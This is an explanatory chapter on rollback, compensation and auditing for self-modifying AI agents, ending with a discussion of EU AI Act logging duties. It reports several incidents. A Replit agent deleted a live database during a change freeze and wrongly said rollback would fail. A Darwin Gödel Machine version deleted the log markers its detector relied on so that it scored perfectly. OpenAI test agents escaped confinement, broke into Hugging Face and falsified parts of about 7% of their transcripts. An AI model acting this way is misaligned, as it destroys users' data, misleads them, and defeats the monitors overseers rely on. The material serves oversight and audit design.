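Software updates have the same problem, because an attacker who cannot forge a new release may offer an old, genuine one that has a known weakness and still passes the signature check. Android's Verified Boot gives each release a number and stores the lowest number the device will accept in tamper-evident storage. The device will not start a release with a lower number. It raises the minimum only after a new release has started successfully, so that a broken update doesn't leave it with nothing to run.

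A single minimum version number doesn't work for a branching history. To exclude v3, the operator would have to set the minimum to 4, which would also exclude v2, a sound version, and still allow v5 and v6. The protected layer should instead list the hash of each barred version and the reason it was barred, and the supervisor should check this list before starting any version. The agent must not have write access to the list.

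The attachment flaw in v2 remains. The operator can activate v8 with the download tool switched off, then add v3's attachment fix to v8 to make a new candidate, v9, which has to pass the gate. This is easier if each edit is small, because the fix and the date fault are then in separate versions. If v2's flaw is too serious even for restricted use, it is better to leave the system off until v9 is ready.

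### Effects outside the sandbox

While v5 was running, it emailed 40 customers the wrong delivery date and rented a cloud server. Restoring v2 does not unsend the emails or cancel the rental, and Krentsel and colleagues say that no rollback in Exo undoes such outside effects. An action that looks local can also have an outside effect. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) gives disclosure as an example, since restoring a file does not show that nobody read it.

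The usual remedy is compensation, a new action that offsets an earlier one. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains the older database idea behind it, called a saga. A saga splits a long job into small steps and pairs each step with an action that can undo its effects. If the job fails after step 3, the system runs the compensating actions for steps 3, 2 and 1, in that order. For v5, the operator would shut down the server and send 40 corrections. This would not reverse the rental charge or any plans customers had made around the wrong date.

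Compensation can fail too. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that it is a separate operation with its own permissions and dependencies, and warns that an error message does not prove that nothing happened. If the request to rent the server timed out, the provider may have started it anyway, so the operator has to check the provider's records before deciding what to undo.

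Letting a model choose the compensating actions adds another risk. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM writes these actions when it plans a job and runs them in reverse order if the job fails. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* objects that the model may invent the wrong action or the wrong inputs for it. Fixed actions that a person has reviewed are safer, and the faulty version should have no part in running them. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for self-evolving agents, records outside effects but does not reverse them, and would treat any compensation as a new action that needs its own authorisation.

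A rollback can cause new outside effects. If an agent has sent 40 emails and the operator restores its memory from before then, the agent has no record of sending them and may send them again. It may also reuse an approval that was valid for only one payment. So the list of completed outside actions has to be stored in a protected layer that rollbacks don't change, and the restored agent has to check it before acting.

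Delaying an effect is often easier than compensating for it. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) describes a system that holds an agent's irreversible actions until it has checked the whole task. An operator could similarly hold a new version's emails and release them once a day. The 40 wrong dates might then never have been sent. The delay is a problem for work that depends on quick replies, and it helps only if someone or something detects the fault before the emails are released.

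Some actions are reversible only for a while. MemTX gives the example of a refund, which a company can cancel until it settles. An operator who finds v3's fault after a month will have fewer options than one who finds it the next day, so the list of outside actions should include the date each one becomes final.

### Testing rollback before relying on it

In July 2025 an agent from Replit, which sells AI coding tools, deleted a live company database during a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Jason Lemkin, the entrepreneur testing the tool, asked about recovery, the agent told him rollback would not work. Lemkin wrote in a post, which LatestLY reproduces, that the agent had also claimed to have destroyed all versions of the database.

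The agent was wrong, and Lemkin got the data back. He posted that the rollback worked, but Fortune reported a manual recovery, so it is unclear which function he used. The Stack found that, according to Replit's documentation, rollback included database changes. The same passage described rollback as affecting the "entire development environment", so it is unclear whether this applied to live databases. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said afterwards that the company was separating development databases from live ones and improving rollback.

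A self-modifying agent could make the same mistake at least as easily as Replit's agent, which was not modifying itself. A language model can give a confident answer about recovery without having tried it, and a self-modifying agent may also have changed the tools it describes. An operator who believed the answer Lemkin got might have started rebuilding the database from scratch and overwritten recoverable data. If an agent instead wrongly promised that rollback would work, it would encourage an operator to risk changes that could not be undone.

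The operator can find out whether a rollback works by practising one. The operator restores an old version into a separate sandbox with no credentials, checks its hashes against the log, runs the gate's tests and times the whole process. The version should be several weeks old, because an older version is more likely to need libraries, memory snapshots or a hosted model that are no longer available.

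## Auditing the history and judging whether containment held

A rollback drill tests whether recovery would work. To find out whether any version has already done something it shouldn't have, the operator needs an audit of the history, preferably by someone who neither built nor runs the system.

### Fixing the claim

The auditor first writes down the claim to be tested, naming the versions, the period and the limit. "The system was safe" is too vague, because nobody could say what evidence would refute it. Two usable claims are "in September, no version from v2 to v6 connected to anything except the model channel" and "no version handled live work without the gate's approval". Confirming one would tell the auditor little about the other. Testing the connection claim takes network records, while testing the approval claim takes the lineage log and the host's record of what it started.

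*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also recommends choosing the target before reading any logs, because the target determines how much proof the auditor needs. If the question is whether an agent ever deleted a database, one confirmed case settles it. The search should be broad, since a person can quickly dismiss a false alarm but never sees a case that the search missed. If the question is whether breaking a rule raises an agent's score, false alarms and missed cases both distort the answer. Claims about containment are mostly like the database question.

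The auditor should decide in advance how to report missing evidence. If the network records for one week are gone, the auditor should report the result for that week as "unknown". "No evidence of a breach" would be true, but most readers would take it to mean that someone had looked for one.

### Collecting the records and looking for gaps

The auditor then obtains records from places the system cannot reach, such as the host's network and process records, the log's roots from a witness, the model provider's bill and the email provider's list of sent messages. It is best to request these directly from whoever holds them, because an operator who gathers the evidence also decides what to leave out.

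The auditor next checks the log's integrity by comparing it with the earliest roots that outsiders hold. This comparison cannot reveal events that were never logged, so the auditor also has to look for gaps.

The practical way to find missing log entries is to count the same events in two records. Suppose the lineage log has 600 test entries, but the host created 612 sandboxes. The 12 extra sandboxes may have been failed starts or discarded tests, and the operator has to account for each one. The auditor can also compare the model calls on the provider's bill with those in the transcripts, and check whether the gate approved every version that the supervisor started.

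Kirgis and colleagues note that an agent's instructions may be spread across the benchmark, the harness and the model provider, so it can take work to reconstruct what the agent saw. Without the full instructions, an auditor can't tell whether an agent broke a rule or never received it. Kirgis and colleagues also want the log to include the grader's input, criteria and decision, because grading is a common source of error.

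A network record with no unexpected connections means little if the monitor was off, so the auditor also needs to check that it was running. Routine traffic to the language model should appear throughout the record. An hour with tool calls in the transcripts but no model traffic in the network record suggests that the monitor failed. For later audits, the host can make harmless test connections at times that only the auditor knows, and the auditor can check that they all appear.

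The auditor then compares the agents' transcripts with the host and network records. This comparison misses data that left through a permitted service, so the auditor also needs that service's own records. A lack of reports from outsiders is only weak evidence that containment held. When Anthropic contacted two of the organisations that its models had broken into, neither had noticed.

### Reading the changes that matter most

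The auditor reads the edits only after these checks. The auditor should start with edits that affect permissions, network access, memory, logging, tests or build tools, along with edits that the system later reversed and edits followed by an unusual jump in score.

An additional experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine provides a good example of such a jump. Zhang and colleagues used the system to fix a fault in its language model. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without using the tool. In one case it wrote that six tests had passed, though it had run none of them. The search lasted 150 iterations, and each version attempted only three SWE-bench tasks, because a version that showed the fault on one task would probably show it on others.

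To detect the fault, the harness wrote special markers into the log whenever the agent actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. On each task, a version could earn one point for avoiding imitation and, if it did, a second point for using tools in every model call. Its score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2.

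Node 96, one of the archived versions, scored 1.67. Its ancestors had first improved the record of tool use and then tried remedies such as deleting false tool results from the model's text. Zhang and colleagues found no gaming in this version. Node 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications because the second removed the code that wrote the markers, although the instructions said not to change the markers. Without them, the detector could not catch imitated tool calls even if the model was still producing them.

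Anyone who judged by the scores would have chosen node 114, even though its edit deleted lines that the detector needed. A reader could find the deletion by comparing the two versions of the file in the lineage, but had to know that the detector used those lines to see why it mattered. The edit itself looked harmless. It replaced the lines with a new log format, which a code comment described as a "structured format instead of text markers". An auditor should therefore learn where each check gets its evidence before reading any edits.

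Zhang and colleagues hid the detector's code from the agents after finding that agents gamed the detector more often when they could see it. The agent at node 114 was still able to delete the markers, because agents could edit the code that produced them. If the host had recorded tool calls itself, deleting the markers would have gained the agent nothing.

Node 96 is also worth re-examining, because deleting a false test result stops the agent from relying on it but also removes the evidence that the model produced it. An auditor with the raw model output and the host's record of tool calls could check whether the model had stopped imitating tool output or the harness was only deleting the imitations.

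### How much a random sample misses

A long-running system may produce too many changes for anyone to read them all. Suppose there are 500, two of them harmful, and the auditor reads 50 at random. The chance that one particular harmful change falls outside the sample is 450/500. If it does, the chance that the other one does too is 449/499. The chance of missing both is therefore

(450/500) × (449/499) ≈ 0.81

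| Changes read | Chance of missing both | Chance of finding both |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 81% | 1% |
| 100 | 64% | 4% |
| 250 | 25% | 25% |
| 342 | 9.9% | 47% |
| 450 | 1% | 81% |

If two of the 500 changes are harmful, the auditor has to read a random sample of 342 to bring the chance of missing both below 10%. Even then, the chance of finding both is slightly under half. Sampling works better when harmful changes are more common. If there are ten among the 500, a sample of 50 misses all of them 35% of the time.

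These figures assume that the auditor recognises every harmful change they review. If they recognise only four out of five, the chance of missing both harmful changes in 342 reviews is about 20%. Some harm also comes from a combination of edits. For example, one edit might save private text to a cache, and another, weeks later, might send the cache's contents to a web service. Each could look harmless alone, and a sample of 50 has only a 1% chance of containing both.

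Reading every change in the risky categories and a random sample of the rest is better than sampling the whole history at random. If 60 of 500 changes touch permissions, logging or the network, reading all 60 is more useful than reading 60 picked at random from the 500. Sampling the rest is still worthwhile because a harmful change among the supposedly minor ones means that the categories are wrong.

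A language model can do some of the sorting. Kirgis and colleagues advise writing explicit criteria, refining them on example logs, and then comparing the model's labels with human ones on logs not used for refinement. They answer the objection that the model needs an auditor too by arguing that looking for one specific behaviour in a log is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. That argument is reasonable for something like a deleted database, but less convincing for an edit like node 114's, which is suspicious only to a reader who knows how a different program works.

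The auditor can measure how often the model misses faulty edits by planting edits with known faults. If the model finds 18 of 20, it missed 10% in the test, but with so few cases its true miss rate could still be around 30%.

### Replaying versions and testing a rollback

The auditor can replay a sample of runs to check whether the records match what the software does. The auditor rebuilds a recorded version, restores its memory snapshot and gives the harness the model responses and tool results from the transcript. With the same inputs, the harness should request the same tool calls. If it doesn't, the transcript, the source or the list of inputs may contain an error, or the harness may depend on something unrecorded, such as the time of day. This kind of replay works even after a hosting company has withdrawn the original model.

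Zhou and colleagues note that recorded dependencies and tool versions make many coding results repeatable, though changes in the environment limit this. The auditor should pick the sample of versions to replay only after the operator has handed over the records, so the operator can't prepare just the ones that will replay well.

Rerunning a version with a live model can show how it usually behaves, but the results will vary. If a version originally solved 35 of 60 tasks, chance alone gives that score a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so solving 31 on a second run is not evidence that anyone falsified the first result. Judging a dangerous action takes several reruns. Anthropic found that a model that had stopped an attack by itself continued it in most reruns.

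The tests may be faulty too. Kirgis and colleagues examined a benchmark that simulates an airline's customer service and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. Leaving out those tasks raised the average rate at which agents solved a task in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. An auditor who reads only accepted changes won't discover that a gate has been rejecting good ones because of similar faults in its tests.

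To test rollback, the auditor chooses an old version and watches the operator restore it. The auditor also picks a past rollback from the log and traces what followed. The host's records should show that the restored version started, and the auditor should find a correction or an explanation for each effect the faulty version had outside the sandbox. If the log has a rollback entry but the host never started the restored version, the operator recorded a recovery that did not happen.

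### How long OpenAI took to find out

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were not modifying themselves, so the case says nothing direct about self-modification. It is useful here because the published dates show how long an operator with monitoring and detailed records can take to learn what its agents have done. This timeline comes from the technical report by OpenAI:

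| Date in 2026 | Days from start of intrusion | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | −14 | An alert leads responders to unusual activity in a security test. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
| 5 July | −6 | After another alert, responders find that agents have compromised an internal service. They take it offline that day. |
| 7 July | −4 | Security tests resume. |
| 8 July | −3 | Agents reach the public internet. |
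| 11–13 July | 0 to 2 | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | 5 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unknown attacker. |
| 17 July | 6 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data is affected. |
| 19 July | 8 | A new alert starts another investigation at OpenAI. |
| 20 July | 9 | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved, informs Hugging Face and begins containment. |
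| 25 July | 14 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model mainly responsible. |

Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI could make the connection only by comparing both companies' records, since Hugging Face's showed an attacker and OpenAI's showed agents misbehaving in a test.

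OpenAI also had earlier warnings. Around late May, an internal team noticed an agent with unauthorized internet access. The alerts on 27 June and 5 July also came before the intrusion, so the monitoring worked to some extent. But staff let the run continue after the first alert. After the second, they fixed the weaknesses they had found and restarted the tests two days later. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know how significant the agents' activity was, and concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

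OpenAI gave outside researchers access to its records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents the findings of two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of them, always on a small scale. This finding is a strong reason to check transcripts against records that agents cannot alter.

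The investigation was serious but limited. The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, and worked from about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time with a fuller set of transcripts because they had reported that the earlier data was incomplete. Even then, the data omitted a small fraction of the relevant activity. The transcripts were so long that the researchers relied heavily on AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable", to read them.

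OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation, which left out OpenAI's own detection and response. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, so the investigation does not confirm the internal dates in the timeline. OpenAI engaged other outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. METR says OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those noted in the text. Other companies that invite auditors should expect them to ask for at least this much access, and should also let them examine the company's response.

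### When a log can limit harm

A log stops nothing by itself. It can reduce the harm from an incident only if someone, or a monitoring program, reads it and acts. Let D be the time from the start of the unwanted behaviour until its detection, R the further time until a response takes effect, and T the time from the start until the harm is complete. A response that comes after T cannot prevent any of the harm, so the log can limit it only if

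D + R < T

If harm builds up at a steady rate a, an early enough response prevents a × (T − D − R) of it. Suppose a faulty version sends ten wrong emails an hour until it has contacted 480 customers, so T is 48 hours. Someone who notices after 23 hours (D) and needs another hour to stop the system (R) prevents 240 of the emails. If D + R is 48 hours or more, all the emails will have been sent, though the log is still useful for writing corrections.

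D includes the time an entry waits for a reader. If reviews happen every w hours, a fault that starts just after one review waits w hours for the next. If a review takes four hours and stopping the system takes two, the operator in this example needs w + 4 + 2 < 48, so reviews have to be less than 42 hours apart. Even then, in the worst case the operator prevents only the last few emails. If each email does serious harm by itself, T is close to zero for the first one, and any review after it is sent comes too late.

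In the Hugging Face case, T was about two or three days if the clock starts on 11 July, while D + R was at least nine days, so the condition fails by a wide margin. It also fails if the clock starts on 8 July, when the agents reached the internet, because T was then at most about five or six days and D + R was twelve. The June alert came early enough to prevent the intrusion, but no sufficient response followed. Faster monitoring would not have helped unless the person who got the alert had clear instructions and the authority to stop the run.

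An operator can shorten the detection time D with automatic alerts, and the response time R with a switch that staff can use to cut off the network without first holding a meeting. The operator can also lengthen T, the time before harm occurs, for example by holding outgoing emails for a day so that a reviewer can check them. LogAct goes further by requiring the agent to log what it intends to do and wait for approval before acting. OpenAI says that monitoring it already uses in its products would have recognised this incident as unsafe, but it had left those controls out of the test to measure what the models could do. Operators who remove safeguards for testing need others that don't interfere with the measurement, such as an outside monitor that can end the run.

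### What each record supports

An audit report should cite the record behind each conclusion, because readers tend to assume that a large collection of logs covers everything.

| Record | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage log | Which recorded version came from which, and why the gate accepted it | Whether every version that ran has an entry |
| Roots held by a witness | That nobody has changed the covered entries | Whether the entries were true when written |
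| Comparison of source code | What an edit changed | How the new code behaves with a live model |
| Test scores | How a version did under a particular scorer | Whether the scorer measured the right thing |
| Agent transcripts | What the harness reported | What happened on the host |
| Host network record | Which connections passed the monitored point, and how much data they carried | What the recipient did with the data, and any unmonitored path |
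| Provenance and hash checks | That the approved program was the one that started | Whether the approved program was safe |
| Rollback entry | That the operator recorded a return to an earlier version | Whether anyone dealt with the outside effects |
| Rollback drill | That one version was recoverable on one day | Whether other versions are |
| Other parties' records | Effects that reached those parties and that they noticed | Effects on anyone the auditor didn't ask |

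To conclude that containment held, an auditor needs a working record of every path out of the sandbox, an explanation for every entry in that record, and permissions narrow enough to make the explanations believable. The lineage log does not record those paths. Even if complete and accurate, it would look the same whether or not a candidate had sent private data to a stranger, unless the operator had chosen to copy network events into it.

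### Confined research and live systems

There is a good case that traceable lineage is enough for confined research. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents never did live work, so if a reviewer finds node 114 a month late, the researchers have lost only some time and money. They can pick another version from the archive, and they have no customers to notify. The detection condition hardly matters when there is no outside harm. Zhang and colleagues say they are confident that their work was never unsafe, but add that scaled-up versions could be.

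The weak point is the assumption that the research was confined. Anthropic believed that its security tests had no internet access, and OpenAI had designed controls to keep its agents off the open internet. An archive of code changes cannot show whether confinement held, so confined research needs a host network record that someone has read, as well as the lineage. This adds little work, because the only traffic should be to the language model and anything else stands out.

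In a live system, an unwanted message looks much like the hundreds of legitimate ones around it, and its effects begin when it arrives. The operator still needs the lineage to find the faulty version and its descendants, but the first harm has usually happened by the time anyone consults it. So the operator also needs narrow permissions for the system, delays on irreversible actions, and a monitor that can stop the system.

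Ordinary software companies can release new versions every day with little more than version control, logs and a way to roll back, because their developers usually understand a change before they release it and the program doesn't choose its own next change. A self-modifying system that activates a new version every four hours goes through six versions between daily reviews, so most of what the reviewer learns concerns versions that no longer run. A live system that changes itself only once a month, after a person has read the edit, is much closer to ordinary software and could reasonably rely more on its lineage.

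### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logging only for high-risk systems, which it defines mainly by their use, so a coding agent doesn't become high-risk merely by modifying itself. *Article 12* (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the system's provider and deployer. For certain biometric identification systems, they must also include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

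Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not mention rollback or require tamper evidence, so a log that an administrator can rewrite could still comply with its wording. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (a paper presented through ICML, a machine learning conference) argues that records of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI systems share, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. For a self-modifying system, this is a reason to record the evidence a human approver saw as well as the approval.

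Article 19 requires providers to keep logs under their control for at least six months, according to a guide by Flux Point Studios, a software vendor. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* gives the same minimum for deployers under Article 26. Six months is short for an audit. Anthropic's January incident came to light after about seven months, so an operator who deleted logs at the legal minimum would have destroyed the evidence before anyone knew to look for it.

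These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment, published on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The Act covers systems already on the market by the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A self-modifying system could bring itself under the Act by rewriting its own design, so the operator should keep a copy of the version running on the relevant date for comparison.

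A change to a system is a substantial modification if it is made after the system goes on the market or into service, the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment, and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage of the Act, says that a system modified in this way counts as new and needs a new assessment, and gives a change of software architecture as an example. It exempts systems that continue to learn if the provider determined the changes in advance and the assessment covered them. The binding rule, quoted in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, also requires the technical documentation to describe these changes.

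It is unclear how far this exemption extends to a system that rewrites its harness. A provider could plausibly specify in advance that prompts may change within tested limits, but could hardly describe every tool an agent might invent. The safest course is for the gate to compare each candidate with the documented range and hold anything outside it until a new assessment is done. Assessing every candidate would not be feasible for a system that produces one every four hours, so in high-risk uses the exemption will probably determine how much the system may edit.

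The amendment also lets the Commission's AI Office inspect the systems it supervises, mainly those built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. The Office can order an operator to provide access, explain the system and retain data, and it can appoint independent auditors. An operator who answers its requests with incomplete or misleading information can be fined.
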